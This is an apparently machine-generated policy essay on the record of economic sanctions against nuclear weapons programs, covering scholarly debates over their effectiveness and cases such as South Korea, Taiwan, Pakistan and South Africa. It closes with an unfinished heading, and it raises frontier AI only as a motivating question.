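# Economic Sanctions Against Nuclear and Missile Programs: Their Record, and Whether They Could Deter a State Building Frontier AI

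## What sanctions are and how they could stop a weapons program

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, aid or travel that a state or group of states (the sender) imposes on another state, a firm or a person (the target) to change or punish its conduct. Since the 1970s, governments have used them against states they suspected of building nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. South Africa and Libya gave up their weapons programs, while North Korea went on to test a bomb. Scholars still argue over how much sanctions contributed to these outcomes. That debate now also bears on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. If governments ever agree to limit frontier AI, they will need a way to respond to a state that stays outside the agreement and builds such systems anyway, and sanctions are the obvious option short of war.

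US law contains no single definition of sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sanctions Primer* points out. *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts* (Jentleson 2000) proposes defining them as the denial, or threatened denial, of economic relations by one or more states to another in order to influence its behavior on noneconomic matters or limit its military capabilities. This definition includes threats that are never carried out and measures that weaken the target's arsenal without changing its leaders' decisions. It excludes rewards and disputes over tariffs and market access.

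### Kinds of sanctions and who imposes them

An arms embargo bans the sale of weapons. Export controls also cover goods with both civilian and military uses. A firm needs a licence to ship a listed machine tool or vacuum pump abroad, and its government can refuse to grant one. A sender can also cut off aid and loans, or ban trade, most painfully by refusing to buy the target's oil. An asset freeze locks up the money and property that a person, firm or government holds in the sender's territory. Financial exclusion cuts the target's banks off from foreign banking, which makes even lawful trade hard to pay for. Secondary sanctions extend these measures by penalizing firms in third countries that keep dealing with the target.

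Embargoes and export controls deny a state specific goods and technology. Oil bans, aid cuts and financial measures reduce the money it has, and its government chooses what to cut. A government that puts nuclear weapons first can protect the weapons budget and let hospitals or consumers bear the loss.

The widest sanctions come from the United Nations (UN) Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, the Council first determines that such a threat exists. It may then order measures short of force, including a complete or partial break in economic relations, transport and communications. If it finds those inadequate, it may turn to military action. Member states must carry out the Council's decisions, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. The UN Security Council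 (2023) counted 31 sanctions programs up to April of that year, the first against Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe.

The United States can impose sanctions more easily on its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026), most presidential sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict transactions by executive order. The State Department handles arms sales, aid and visas. The Treasury blocks property and controls access to the dollar and to American banks, while the Commerce Department licenses exports. Congress also writes sanctions into law but usually lets the president waive them.

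The European Union carries out every UN sanction, sometimes adds stricter measures, and adopts others on its own initiative, usually for twelve months at a time, according to the Council of the European Union's *Types of sanctions the EU adopts*. Its member governments must agree unanimously, as the Council's *Why the EU adopts sanctions* explains, so any one of them can block a measure. An American president does not need other governments' agreement, which is one reason so much of the record on weapons programs concerns American policy.

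### What a weapons program needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a design that makes the material explode, and a means of delivery. Getting the material is the hard part, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes this step as technically challenging. There are two ways to make the material.

One way to make material for a nuclear weapon is to enrich uranium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Power reactors need only a few percent. Iran's reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium is usually defined as about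 90 percent uranium-235, according to NTI's *Nuclear 101*. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium, which is why a civilian enrichment plant worries other governments.

The alternative is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. Engineers then separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). The Center notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, assumes eight kilograms is enough for a first-generation bomb.

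The choice of material affects the weapon's design. A gun-type weapon quickly brings together two pieces of highly enriched uranium. An implosion weapon evenly compresses a sphere of material, which is harder to engineer but takes less uranium. Plutonium works only in implosion weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Weapon Materials Basics*. A missile can carry only a small, light warhead, so a state with enough material for a crude device may still be far from having a weapon it can deliver by missile.

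Some of these steps depend on imports far more than others. The physics of a simple bomb has been public for decades, so export controls cannot keep it from a state. A newcomer is far more likely to need foreign help with reactors, reprocessing plants, the special metals, pumps and electronics that go into centrifuges, and the engines and guidance systems of missiles. Iraq, for example, was negotiating with Italy for a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing facility when Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981. *Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime* (Paul, 1996) recounts that the talks then stopped because Italy feared further Israeli attacks. Exporting states coordinate their controls on nuclear goods through the Nuclear Suppliers Group and on missile goods through the Missile Technology Control Regime. Programs depend less on imports as they mature, and a foreign ban on centrifuge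 parts has little effect once a state can make its own.

### The treaty and the inspectors

Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Every other member agrees in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons and in Article III to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* traces how both duties apply to Iran, which ratified the treaty in 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

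A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its exit in January 2003 and argued that it had already served the waiting period under a notice it gave in 1993 and then suspended. The IAEA's Board of Governors responded the next month by declaring the country in further noncompliance and reporting it to the Security Council, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

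Under a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA mostly checks what a state has declared. Inspectors audit records, measure stocks, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras. A separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access so they can also look for undeclared material and facilities. They usually give a day's notice for this access, and sometimes two hours'. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol.

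None of this lets inspectors enter a site by force. Iran has kept them out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) to the IAEA Board, noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. Sanctions have the same weakness when they depend on inspectors to establish a violation or confirm that it has ended.

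The treaty's text contains no penalties, as Paul observes. Sanctions can come instead through the UN Security Council. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2017), the IAEA Board can report a state's noncompliance to the Council, which can then impose sanctions under Chapter VII. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council demanded that it halt certain nuclear work and, when it refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against, and since both hold vetoes in the Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged new Council action unlikely. The legal procedure was the same in both years, but its effect depended on whether the Council's permanent members agreed.

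### Deterrence, denial and compellence

Imposing or threatening sanctions might prevent a state from building a bomb in three ways, which require quite different things of the sender and the target.

Deterrence keeps a state from starting a weapons program. The sender threatens, explicitly or implicitly, to impose a loss greater than the bomb is worth to the target's leaders. Those leaders must expect that the program will be detected and that the sender will carry out the threat. They must also care about the loss, which is more likely if they depend on foreign trade or on people who do. Successful deterrence is hard to study because the states that threats stop never appear on a list of sanctions cases, so the list overrepresents stubborn states (the selection effect). Sanctions on one state might also deter others that are watching, which Paul lists among the arguments for coercion.

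Denial can work without changing the leaders' minds. The sender and other suppliers must together control something that the program needs and cannot easily make or replace. If the controls hold, the target's engineers wait for parts, use worse ones, or spend years learning to make their own. If smugglers or a friendly government supply what is missing, the sender gains little. Successful denial delays a program but does not end it by itself. According to Paul, the delay is valuable because political conditions may change in the meantime, or new leaders may take over and drop the program.

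Compellence has to make a government stop or reverse something it is already doing. The sender must make a clear demand, inflict harm that grows or persists, and convince the target that the harm will end once it complies. The harm has to reach the people who decide, or people who can push them to change course, and those people must come to prefer giving way to holding out. This is difficult because the government has already paid for the program, its scientists and generals may have careers in it, and retreat under foreign pressure is humiliating. Sanctions can even strengthen a population's will to resist, which is one of several ways Jentleson warns they can leave a sender worse off. Compellence succeeds when the target halts or dismantles the forbidden work and outsiders can verify this.

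A single measure can serve more than one of these purposes. A ban on reactor sales denies the target equipment and gives the sender something to trade away later. The purposes can also conflict. A sender focused on denial should keep its controls in place for as long as the program might revive. But it must be ready to lift them if it wants to compel the target, because a target that suspects the sanctions will stay whatever it does has no reason to give anything up.

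### Four outcomes, and who gets the credit

Arguments over whether sanctions worked often conflate four results: economic damage, delay, a negotiated limit, and full abandonment. Economic damage, such as falling exports, rising prices, and a weaker currency, is the easiest to see, but it is at most a means to the other three. Delay means that the program continues but reaches its goal later. A negotiated limit caps the program, for example by holding enrichment to a low level under inspection, usually in return for some sanctions relief. It leaves the state with skills and equipment that it could use again. Full abandonment means that the state gives up the weapons effort and dismantles what it built for it. Sanctions need not produce these results in order. A broad trade ban can impoverish a country without delaying its uranium enrichment, while the loss of one specialized component may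 stall a program and barely affect the economy.

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, is the best-known attempt to score sanctions. It rates each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two ratings and counts 9 or more as a success. By that measure 34 percent of the cases succeeded, a figure that, Jentleson reports, both admirers and critics of sanctions cite in their own support. But a single figure can hide a lot. Because a case needs at least a 3 on both scales, a state could abandon its program entirely and the case would still count as a failure if sanctions played only a modest part. A useful delay may also get a low rating for the result if the sender had publicly demanded abandonment.

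The "contribution" rating is the harder of the two to judge, because governments seldom use sanctions alone. They also negotiate and threaten or use force, and the target's own politics change. By 1995, after four years of embargo, Iraq had reportedly complied with the UN's demand that it destroy its nuclear weapons facilities. But it had also lost a war, and Paul attributes its compliance largely to the terms that the victors imposed. Nobody can test what the embargo or the war would have achieved alone. Iran presents the same difficulty today. UN sanctions returned in 2025, American and Israeli forces struck in June of that year and again from February 2026, and diplomats have kept meeting in between. If Iran accepts new limits next year, advocates of sanctions, force and diplomacy will each credit the policy they favored.

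An observer may credit sanctions with what an army achieved, which is the political scientist Robert Pape's main objection to the 34 percent figure. Jentleson worries more that observers will take a failure as proof that sanctions could not have worked. Sanctions may have done their part while another piece of the strategy failed, or the sender may have designed them badly. He adds that sanctions should be compared with the other policies open to the sender at the time, including their costs. But that comparison can become an excuse, since sanctions may be better than a war and still achieve nothing.

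Better evidence has to come from inside the target state. Procurement records can show whether a missing part delayed the work, and minutes or memoirs can show which harms the leaders discussed before they changed course. American forces captured large numbers of Iraqi government documents in 2003, and South African officials have spoken about their program since it ended, but outsiders have almost nothing comparable for North Korea.

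## Threats that keep weapons programs from starting

The 34 percent success rate in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* comes from 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, 40 of which Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored as successes. They also grouped the cases by the sender's goal. They put nuclear nonproliferation with human rights under "modest" changes of policy, a group in which senders succeeded 33 percent of the time. Some nuclear disputes fit that label. In 1977, for example, Canada withheld uranium from Japan and the European Community until they accepted tighter safeguards. But asking a government to give up its route to the bomb is a larger demand, so the group average is a poor guide to how often sanctions achieve it.

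In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 cases that Hufbauer and his co-authors had counted as successes and accepted five. He credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sender had threatened or applied sanctions before the target moved, and no other explanation is more credible. The last condition accounts for most of the cases he rejects, because the original scoring lets sanctions share the credit, while Pape gives them none if force explains the result better. For example, Hufbauer and his co-authors counted Rhodesia as a success, since the UN imposed sanctions on its white minority government after 1965 and the government gave up power in 1979. Pape argues that sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years and that a guerrilla war forced the government to seek a settlement.

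Pape concludes that force settled 18 of the 40 claimed successes, the target made no meaningful concession in eight, six were trade disputes, and the evidence was inconclusive in three. That leaves five successes in 115 cases, or about 4 percent. He would also remove 30 entries from the full list, mostly trade disputes, embargoes and wartime measures, which leaves 85 cases and a success rate of 6 percent. But he checked only the claimed successes, not the failures, so his recount could only lower the number of successes. One of the remaining five is a nuclear case, South Korea's cancellation of a French reprocessing plant. Pape calls its causes "quite unclear" and credits sanctions because nobody had documented another explanation.

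Both counts start from a list of mostly imposed sanctions. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, added threats. Their data set, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, holds 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 in which a sender threatened sanctions, imposed them, or both. They count a success when the target gives way wholly or in part, or when the two sides negotiate a settlement. For the 664 cases that began with a threat, they also check whether the success came before any sanctions took effect. A threat that the sender had to carry out counts as a failure, even if the sanctions later worked. Unlike Pape, they do not check whether something else caused the concession.

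Bapat and colleagues then ran regressions with every possible combination of 18 factors, 262,143 models in all, to see which results held up. At every stage, they found that senders succeed more often when they work through international institutions and when the costs to the target are severe. Pape had found no significant relationship between economic loss and success. The results may differ partly because of measurement. Pape used the percentage loss of national income in 85 cases, very few of them successes, while Bapat and colleagues used a yes-or-no judgment of severity in several hundred cases.

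Even this data set includes a case only if a sender made a threat. A government that considers building a bomb, sees what happened to others, and quietly drops the idea is missing from all three counts.

### The decision to start

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built his account of nonproliferation around those missing cases. He set it out in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) and extended it in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018). Its starting point is that leaders think about sanctions before they start a weapons program. In simplified form, a state starts one if

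B > p × S + C

where B is the benefit its leaders expect from the bomb, p the probability that they will suffer sanctions, S the cost of those sanctions to them, and C the cost of the program itself. The probability covers both detection and follow-through. A sender that would certainly punish a program it found, but would find only half of them, has a p of one half.

Making a threat of sanctions more credible mainly changes the behavior of states that depend on the country making it. In an example with invented numbers, two governments each value the bomb at 100 and would spend 20 on the program. One depends on American aid and protection and would lose 200 under sanctions. The other is nearly self-sufficient and would lose 50. If the chance of sanctions is 10 percent, the expected costs, including the program, are 40 for the first government and 25 for the second, so both go ahead. If the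 chance rises to 60 percent, the costs become 140 and 50, and only the self-sufficient government goes ahead. It would do so even if sanctions were certain, because its costs would be 70, less than the value it places on the bomb.

A toy example, again with invented numbers, shows how the selection effect arises. Forty states are tempted to build a bomb, and a credible threat deters 30 of them. The other ten start programs, the sender sanctions all ten, and one yields. Anyone who looks only at the sanctions episodes will find a success rate of 10 percent, although the threat deterred 75 percent of the states that were tempted.

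Now suppose that nobody believes the threat. All 40 states start programs, the sender imposes sanctions, and 20 give up. The success rate of imposed sanctions is 50 percent, five times as high as before, but 20 programs continue instead of nine. That rate can therefore fall while the policy improves, and a sender that judged itself by the rate might abandon a threat that was working.

Under this theory, imposed sanctions can still succeed, because leaders can misjudge p or S. They may start a program when sanctions look unlikely and then find that the sender's policy has changed. Or they may prepare for American sanctions and instead face sanctions from a broad coalition.

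The toy example assumes that 30 states were tempted, but in the real world that number is unknown. From outside, a government that gave up the idea of a bomb for fear of sanctions looks just like one that never wanted a bomb. A low success rate is therefore consistent with either strong deterrence or none. To tell which is true, one has to look at which states started programs and when.

### Making the threat credible

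For the first two decades of the nuclear age, the United States had no consistent policy against the spread of the bomb. It rarely threatened sanctions, and it considered helping France with its arsenal. Miller argues that China's nuclear test in 1964 and India's in 1974 changed this by making American officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to several more. In 1963 US intelligence analysts judged that India probably would not start a weapons program if China tested. A year later, after the Chinese test, they put the chances of an Indian program at better than even.

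After India's test, Congress limited the president's discretion over sanctions. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most American economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without accepting safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 extended the ban to countries that traded in reprocessing technology and to any state, other than the five recognized nuclear powers, that set off a nuclear device. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 tightened the terms on which American firms could export reactors and fuel. The Pressler Amendment of 1985, which applied only to Pakistan, made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear device. A president reluctant to punish an ally could now cite a legal obligation, and foreign governments could know in advance what penalties a weapons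 program would bring.

Miller tests the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. In the book he measures each country's dependence on the United States through trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. If the theory is right, dependence should discourage weapons programs mainly after 1976, once the threat had become credible. The data fit this. In the later period, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue the bomb, even when he controls for whether a state had ratified the NPT. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes that the threat of sanctions largely explains the decline in new programs over time.

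Brown University's research profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. According to Miller, the recent ones have all had insulated, inward-looking governments outside the American sphere of influence.

Sanctions against programs already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent, a record much like the one in the toy example. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes this in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which contains four reviews of Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* and his reply. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002.

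There are two reasons for caution. First, weapons programs are so rare that even a global sample over fifty years includes only a small number of program starts, and judging a few of them differently could affect the result. Second, dependence may affect the value of a bomb as well as the cost of sanctions. A state with American troops on its soil has protection that makes a bomb less useful, so B may be low where S is high. Miller's comparison of the periods before and after 1976 helps with the second problem, because many of these states already had American protection in the earlier period and some, including South Korea and Taiwan, started programs anyway.

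### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea turned to nuclear weapons when it began to doubt American protection. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, traces the change to 1970, when President Richard Nixon decided to cut American forces in the country from 61,000 to 40,000 by withdrawing a combat division. President Park Chung-hee called the news a profound shock. That August, Vice President Spiro Agnew told a press conference in Seoul that all American troops would leave within five years. Park's government also set up two defense agencies that month, and they later explored a nuclear option. Lanoszka dates the start of a serious program to 1972, but according to a CIA report summarized in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park authorized it in late 1974. By then South Korea had signed a contract with a French company to design a reprocessing plant, which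 could have supplied plutonium.

William Burr collected the declassified American records of what followed in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017). *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* offered Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a choice between continuing to press Seoul directly and no longer trying to stop it from buying the plant, relying instead on the NPT, IAEA safeguards and controls among supplier states. The Ford administration kept pressing. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, officials warned that the plant could seriously weaken the rationale and domestic support for America's security relationship with South Korea, and they redrafted an instruction cable to include that concern.

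Canada and France worked with the United States to stop the plant, according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976. The CIA said he did so to avoid friction with the United States. That December, he suspended the weapons program under heavy American pressure.

Taiwan faced a narrower threat. In August 1976 the United States announced that it would delay a shipment of nuclear fuel and the licences for two new power reactors unless Taiwan stopped reprocessing. Early the next year Taiwan dismantled its acknowledged reprocessing facility. Pape recounts that it went on reprocessing at a larger, secret facility until 1988, and by his figures it gathered enough plutonium for at least ten weapons. A spy told American intelligence about the secret plant, and in March 1988 Taiwan announced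 that it was closing it for good. Taiwan handed its plutonium to the United States.

Hufbauer and his co-authors scored the events of 1976 and 1977 as a success. Pape calls them a failure because the concession was insincere. He finds no evidence of any economic threat in 1988 and suggests two other explanations, China's repeated warnings that it would invade if Taiwan deployed nuclear weapons and a possible hint from the United States that it might withdraw its protection. Miller counts both Taiwan and South Korea as successes of the kind his theory allows for programs already under way, because their leaders had started before Congress acted and did not expect sanctions.

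Ordinary trade sanctions did very little in either country. The Hufbauer data show no economic loss for South Korea and a loss of 0.1 percent of national income for Taiwan. Economic fears may still have mattered, because a threat that works is never carried out, and both countries relied on American nuclear technology and fuel. But the CIA's explanation for Park's retreat from the French deal concerns the alliance, and so does the likelier American explanation for Taiwan's retreat in 1988. A threat to loosen a military alliance is not an economic sanction as this history otherwise defines it. Miller's argument covers political as well as economic penalties, so some of the deterrence he finds comes from a threat that only a protector can make.

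Lanoszka doubts that threats against an alliance work as well as this suggests. Park wanted a bomb because he feared that the Americans would leave. A warning that they might leave if he built one would seem to confirm that fear, so in the decision rule it raises both S and B. Lanoszka thinks the protector gets better leverage from the ally's need for its markets and technology. He adds that South Korea was an easy target because its program was still at an early stage.

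The dispute with South Korea did not end in 1976. Jimmy Carter took office promising to withdraw American ground troops from the country, and a new scare over its nuclear intentions followed. In mid-1977 the American ambassador complained that very senior people in Seoul seemed ignorant of the costs and risks of a weapons program, which fits poorly with a theory that leaders weigh those costs and risks. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but South Korean violations of safeguards continued into the early 1980s. Lanoszka adds that American officials kept their pressure on both countries quiet to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may have learned less from these cases than Miller supposes. Even so, Miller's main conclusion, that it is easier to deter an interest in nuclear weapons than to remove one, fits the toy example rather well.

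### When the sender has other priorities

Pakistan began its weapons program in the early 1970s, before the American laws existed. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid under the Symington Amendment because Pakistan was importing enrichment equipment. In December Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American arms to the Afghan resistance. By 1981 Congress had allowed President Ronald Reagan to waive the amendment, and a six-year, $3.2 billion package of economic and military aid followed.

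Pakistan kept enriching uranium. Under the Pressler Amendment, Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified every year until 1989 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify this, and US aid stopped again.

India had little American aid to lose when it tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. The Glenn Amendment, which Congress had strengthened in 1994, required President Bill Clinton to impose sanctions on both. He ended most aid, arms sales and government credit and opposed loans from international lenders. By July Congress had exempted credits for food exports, partly because American wheat farmers stood to lose sales to Pakistan. It soon gave the president wider power to waive the other sanctions. On 22 September 2001, eleven days after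 the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries because he needed Pakistan's help for another war in Afghanistan.

Neither Pakistan nor India is a clean test of deterrence, because Pakistan had started its program and India had set off its first device before Congress made the threat credible. American policy was therefore trying to make them stop, not to keep them from starting. The two cases do affect how likely other governments think it is that the United States will impose the sanctions it threatens. A government watching Pakistan in the 1980s could reasonably have concluded that a state that made itself useful enough to the United States would get a waiver.

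Jayita Sarkar, a historian and one of the four reviewers in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, thinks such exceptions were closer to the rule. In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions, and Carter used waivers to keep sending India reactor fuel after the 1978 act. She argues that if geopolitical interests always decide whether the United States enforces its policy, the policy is selective in practice, whatever officials intend. Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven but still sees a large change. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened sanctions over nuclear weapons and offered nuclear aid to Britain and France after they had the bomb. After 1964 it threatened and imposed sanctions much more often, including on allies.

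Miller finds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons program since the late 1970s, even though all of them could see that Washington waived its sanctions on Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded neighboring Afghanistan. The threat of sanctions may still have deterred them, because they could not count on a similar crisis to win them a waiver. Or fear of sanctions may not have been what held them back.

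The decision rule also leaves out what happens to a state that refrains. Miller discusses this in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS. A threat deters a government only if it believes that restraint will spare it. Let q be the probability that it will suffer the same sanctions even without a weapons program. The deterrent is then (p − q) × S, the extra punishment it expects for starting one. The dependent government in the earlier example valued the bomb at 100, faced a program cost of 20, and would lose 200 under sanctions. With p at 60 percent and q at zero, it refrained. If q rises to 40 percent, the expected penalty for starting falls from 120 to 40. The total cost is then 60, below the 100 it places on the bomb, so it goes ahead.

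In Miller's view, the greater weakness of American policy by 2019 was that other governments doubted sanctions would ever be lifted. In the 1970s, the difficulty had been persuading them that sanctions would be imposed. He argues that the United States further punished Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran after each took steps to limit its nuclear work.

### Which policy did the work?

Any of several other changes in the 1970s could have produced the pattern in Miller's data. The NPT came into force in 1970, exporting states began to coordinate their nuclear controls in the middle of the decade, and the Soviet Union had come to oppose the spread of the bomb. All four reviewers admire the book, and three accept its main claim about sanctions in some form, but all four suspect that Miller credits American laws with an effect that other policies helped produce.

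Miller accounts for whether each state had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Fuhrmann argues that the treaty's existence may have changed expectations for members and non-members alike. Miller compares the years before and after 1976, when the American sanctions laws began. A similar comparison around 1970, when the treaty took effect, could hardly separate the two effects statistically because the periods overlap so much. Miller agrees that the treaty's effect is hard to isolate, but notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programs in the six years when the treaty was in force and the American laws were not. Several of the most worrying states also failed to ratify the treaty at first. This is good evidence that the treaty was not enough by itself, but it does not rule out Fuhrmann's more modest suggestion that the treaty made sanctions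 easier to justify and so made threats more believable.

Andrew Coe, a political scientist, thinks that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He and Jane Vaynman argued that the superpowers colluded to stop all other states from building bombs, because if either let its allies build them, the other would do the same and both would lose influence. An American committee that reviewed the question after China's nuclear test also concluded that the United States could stop proliferation only with Soviet help. Miller replies that Coe and Vaynman give weight to France's acquisition of the bomb, while the documents show that China's test moved Washington to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He may be right about the origins of the policy, but that leaves open how well American threats would have worked if Moscow had been arming its own allies with nuclear weapons, because every dependent state in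 the data made its choice while the other superpower mostly opposed proliferation too.

Coe also objects that rewards should work wherever sanctions do, because a benefit for abstaining, like a penalty, should deter if it is credible and large enough. He argues that France and Pakistan ignored American offers because they expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. Miller denies claiming that rewards are weaker than sanctions. He accepts that rewards mattered in Iran and might have worked in Pakistan if the United States had offered something like a stronger formal alliance.

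Julia Macdonald, also a political scientist, raises a different kind of doubt. She finds Miller's evidence about American decisions rich, but says he mostly infers what the targets believed from what they did. A government may think a threat credible and still defy it. Taiwan might have continued its program because it expected the United States to abandon it anyway, or because it thought it could keep the program secret. Miller accepts this criticism without much argument. He relied on other scholars' accounts because few of the relevant records are open and many are in languages he does not read. This is probably the most serious objection, since his theory is about what leaders expected, and a correlation between dependence and restraint cannot show that they were thinking about sanctions.

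Sarkar adds that the United States was losing economic ground in the 1970s and needed its allies' help to manage the world economy, which left it less able to hurt them. She thinks the laws mostly calmed critics in Congress. Miller points to South Korea and Taiwan, and to the pressure that made France and West Germany more careful about their nuclear exports. These examples show that the United States had real leverage. But they come from the years around 1976 and involve governments it was pressing directly, so they are weaker evidence that the laws silently deterred others.

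Macdonald and Sarkar both ask whether would-be nuclear states gave up because nobody would sell them what they needed. Macdonald notes that the exporters' group formed in the same years as the American laws, while Sarkar stresses how badly Washington struggled to restrain European sellers. Miller doubts that export controls achieve much without sanctions to enforce them. He also asks why the controls would have stopped only countries aligned with the United States, when the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European suppliers all belonged to the group. He replies to Sarkar that the policy took time to work. Before 1980, European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil, but he finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer after that.

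## Denying nuclear supplies: South Africa

South Africa faced export controls as well as the sanctions that Miller thinks must accompany them. Starting in the mid-1970s, foreign governments stopped supplying it with nuclear fuel and then with arms, and in the 1980s foreign banks called in their loans. South Africa built six atomic bombs during those years, then became the only country to dismantle a nuclear arsenal it had built itself.

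### How denial works

To deny supplies to a weapons program, supplier governments first agree to control a list of the materials, machines and parts it would need. Suppose a firm applies for a licence to export valves that resist the corrosive uranium gas used in enrichment. Officials check who the buyer is, what the valves are for and whether they might end up somewhere else. They can refuse the licence, or grant it only if the buyer accepts inspections.

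After a refusal, the target can buy the valves covertly, usually through a front company in a country with looser rules. It can also use valves just below the listed specification and replace them more often, choose a technical route that does not need them, or learn to make them itself. Smuggling gives suppliers another chance to catch the program with each shipment, a risk it avoids by making the valves at home.

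The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Paul calls the test the catalyst for much of the supplier pressure that followed. Seven exporting states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. The guidelines include a "trigger list" of reactors, enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and nuclear materials, whose sale triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards. In 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought a lot of ordinary industrial equipment for its weapons program, the group added a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Its members also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The group now has 48 member governments.

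These controls have several gaps. The guidelines are not a treaty, and the group has no inspectors or penalties of its own. Each member issues its own licences, so a government that wants a sale can interpret the rules loosely. States outside the group can sell what its members refuse. The lists also control equipment better than knowledge, which engineers carry with them, and they do not affect training and equipment that a country received before the rules existed.

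### The fuel cut-off

By then, South Africa had received considerable nuclear help. It had large uranium deposits, and in 1957 it signed a cooperation agreement with the United States under Atoms for Peace, the American program to spread civilian nuclear technology. The United States supplied a research reactor, Safari-1, which ran under IAEA safeguards from 1965. According to MacKinnon's (2025) review of *Disarming Apartheid*, the historian Robin Möser argues in the book that South Africa was able to develop its arsenal chiefly through this program and related technical help.

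By the late 1960s South African scientists had their own enrichment process. Uranium gas mixed with hydrogen swirled at high speed through a stationary tube, which separated the heavier molecules from the lighter ones without centrifuges. Construction of a pilot plant, the Y-plant, began near Pretoria in 1971. Its first stages were running by the end of 1974 and the whole plant by March 1977, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation.

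The American cut-off therefore came late. In 1975 and 1976 the Ford administration imposed the first US nonproliferation sanctions on any country and stopped supplying fuel for Safari-1. The United States kept South Africa's payment for the fuel until 1981. The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act then blocked fuel for Koeberg, a French-built power station near Cape Town. The US Department of Energy had already enriched South African uranium for the plant, but the government refused to let the uranium leave for France and still billed South Africa for the enrichment.

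The United States wanted South Africa to join the NPT and open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. But both reactors were already under safeguards, so the United States was withholding fuel from inspected facilities to get inspectors into an uninspected one, the Y-plant. Despite the cut-off, South Africa could still buy reactor fuel in Europe (Alexander 2012, *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons*), and the Y-plant made fuel for Safari-1.

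### Do embargoes build industries?

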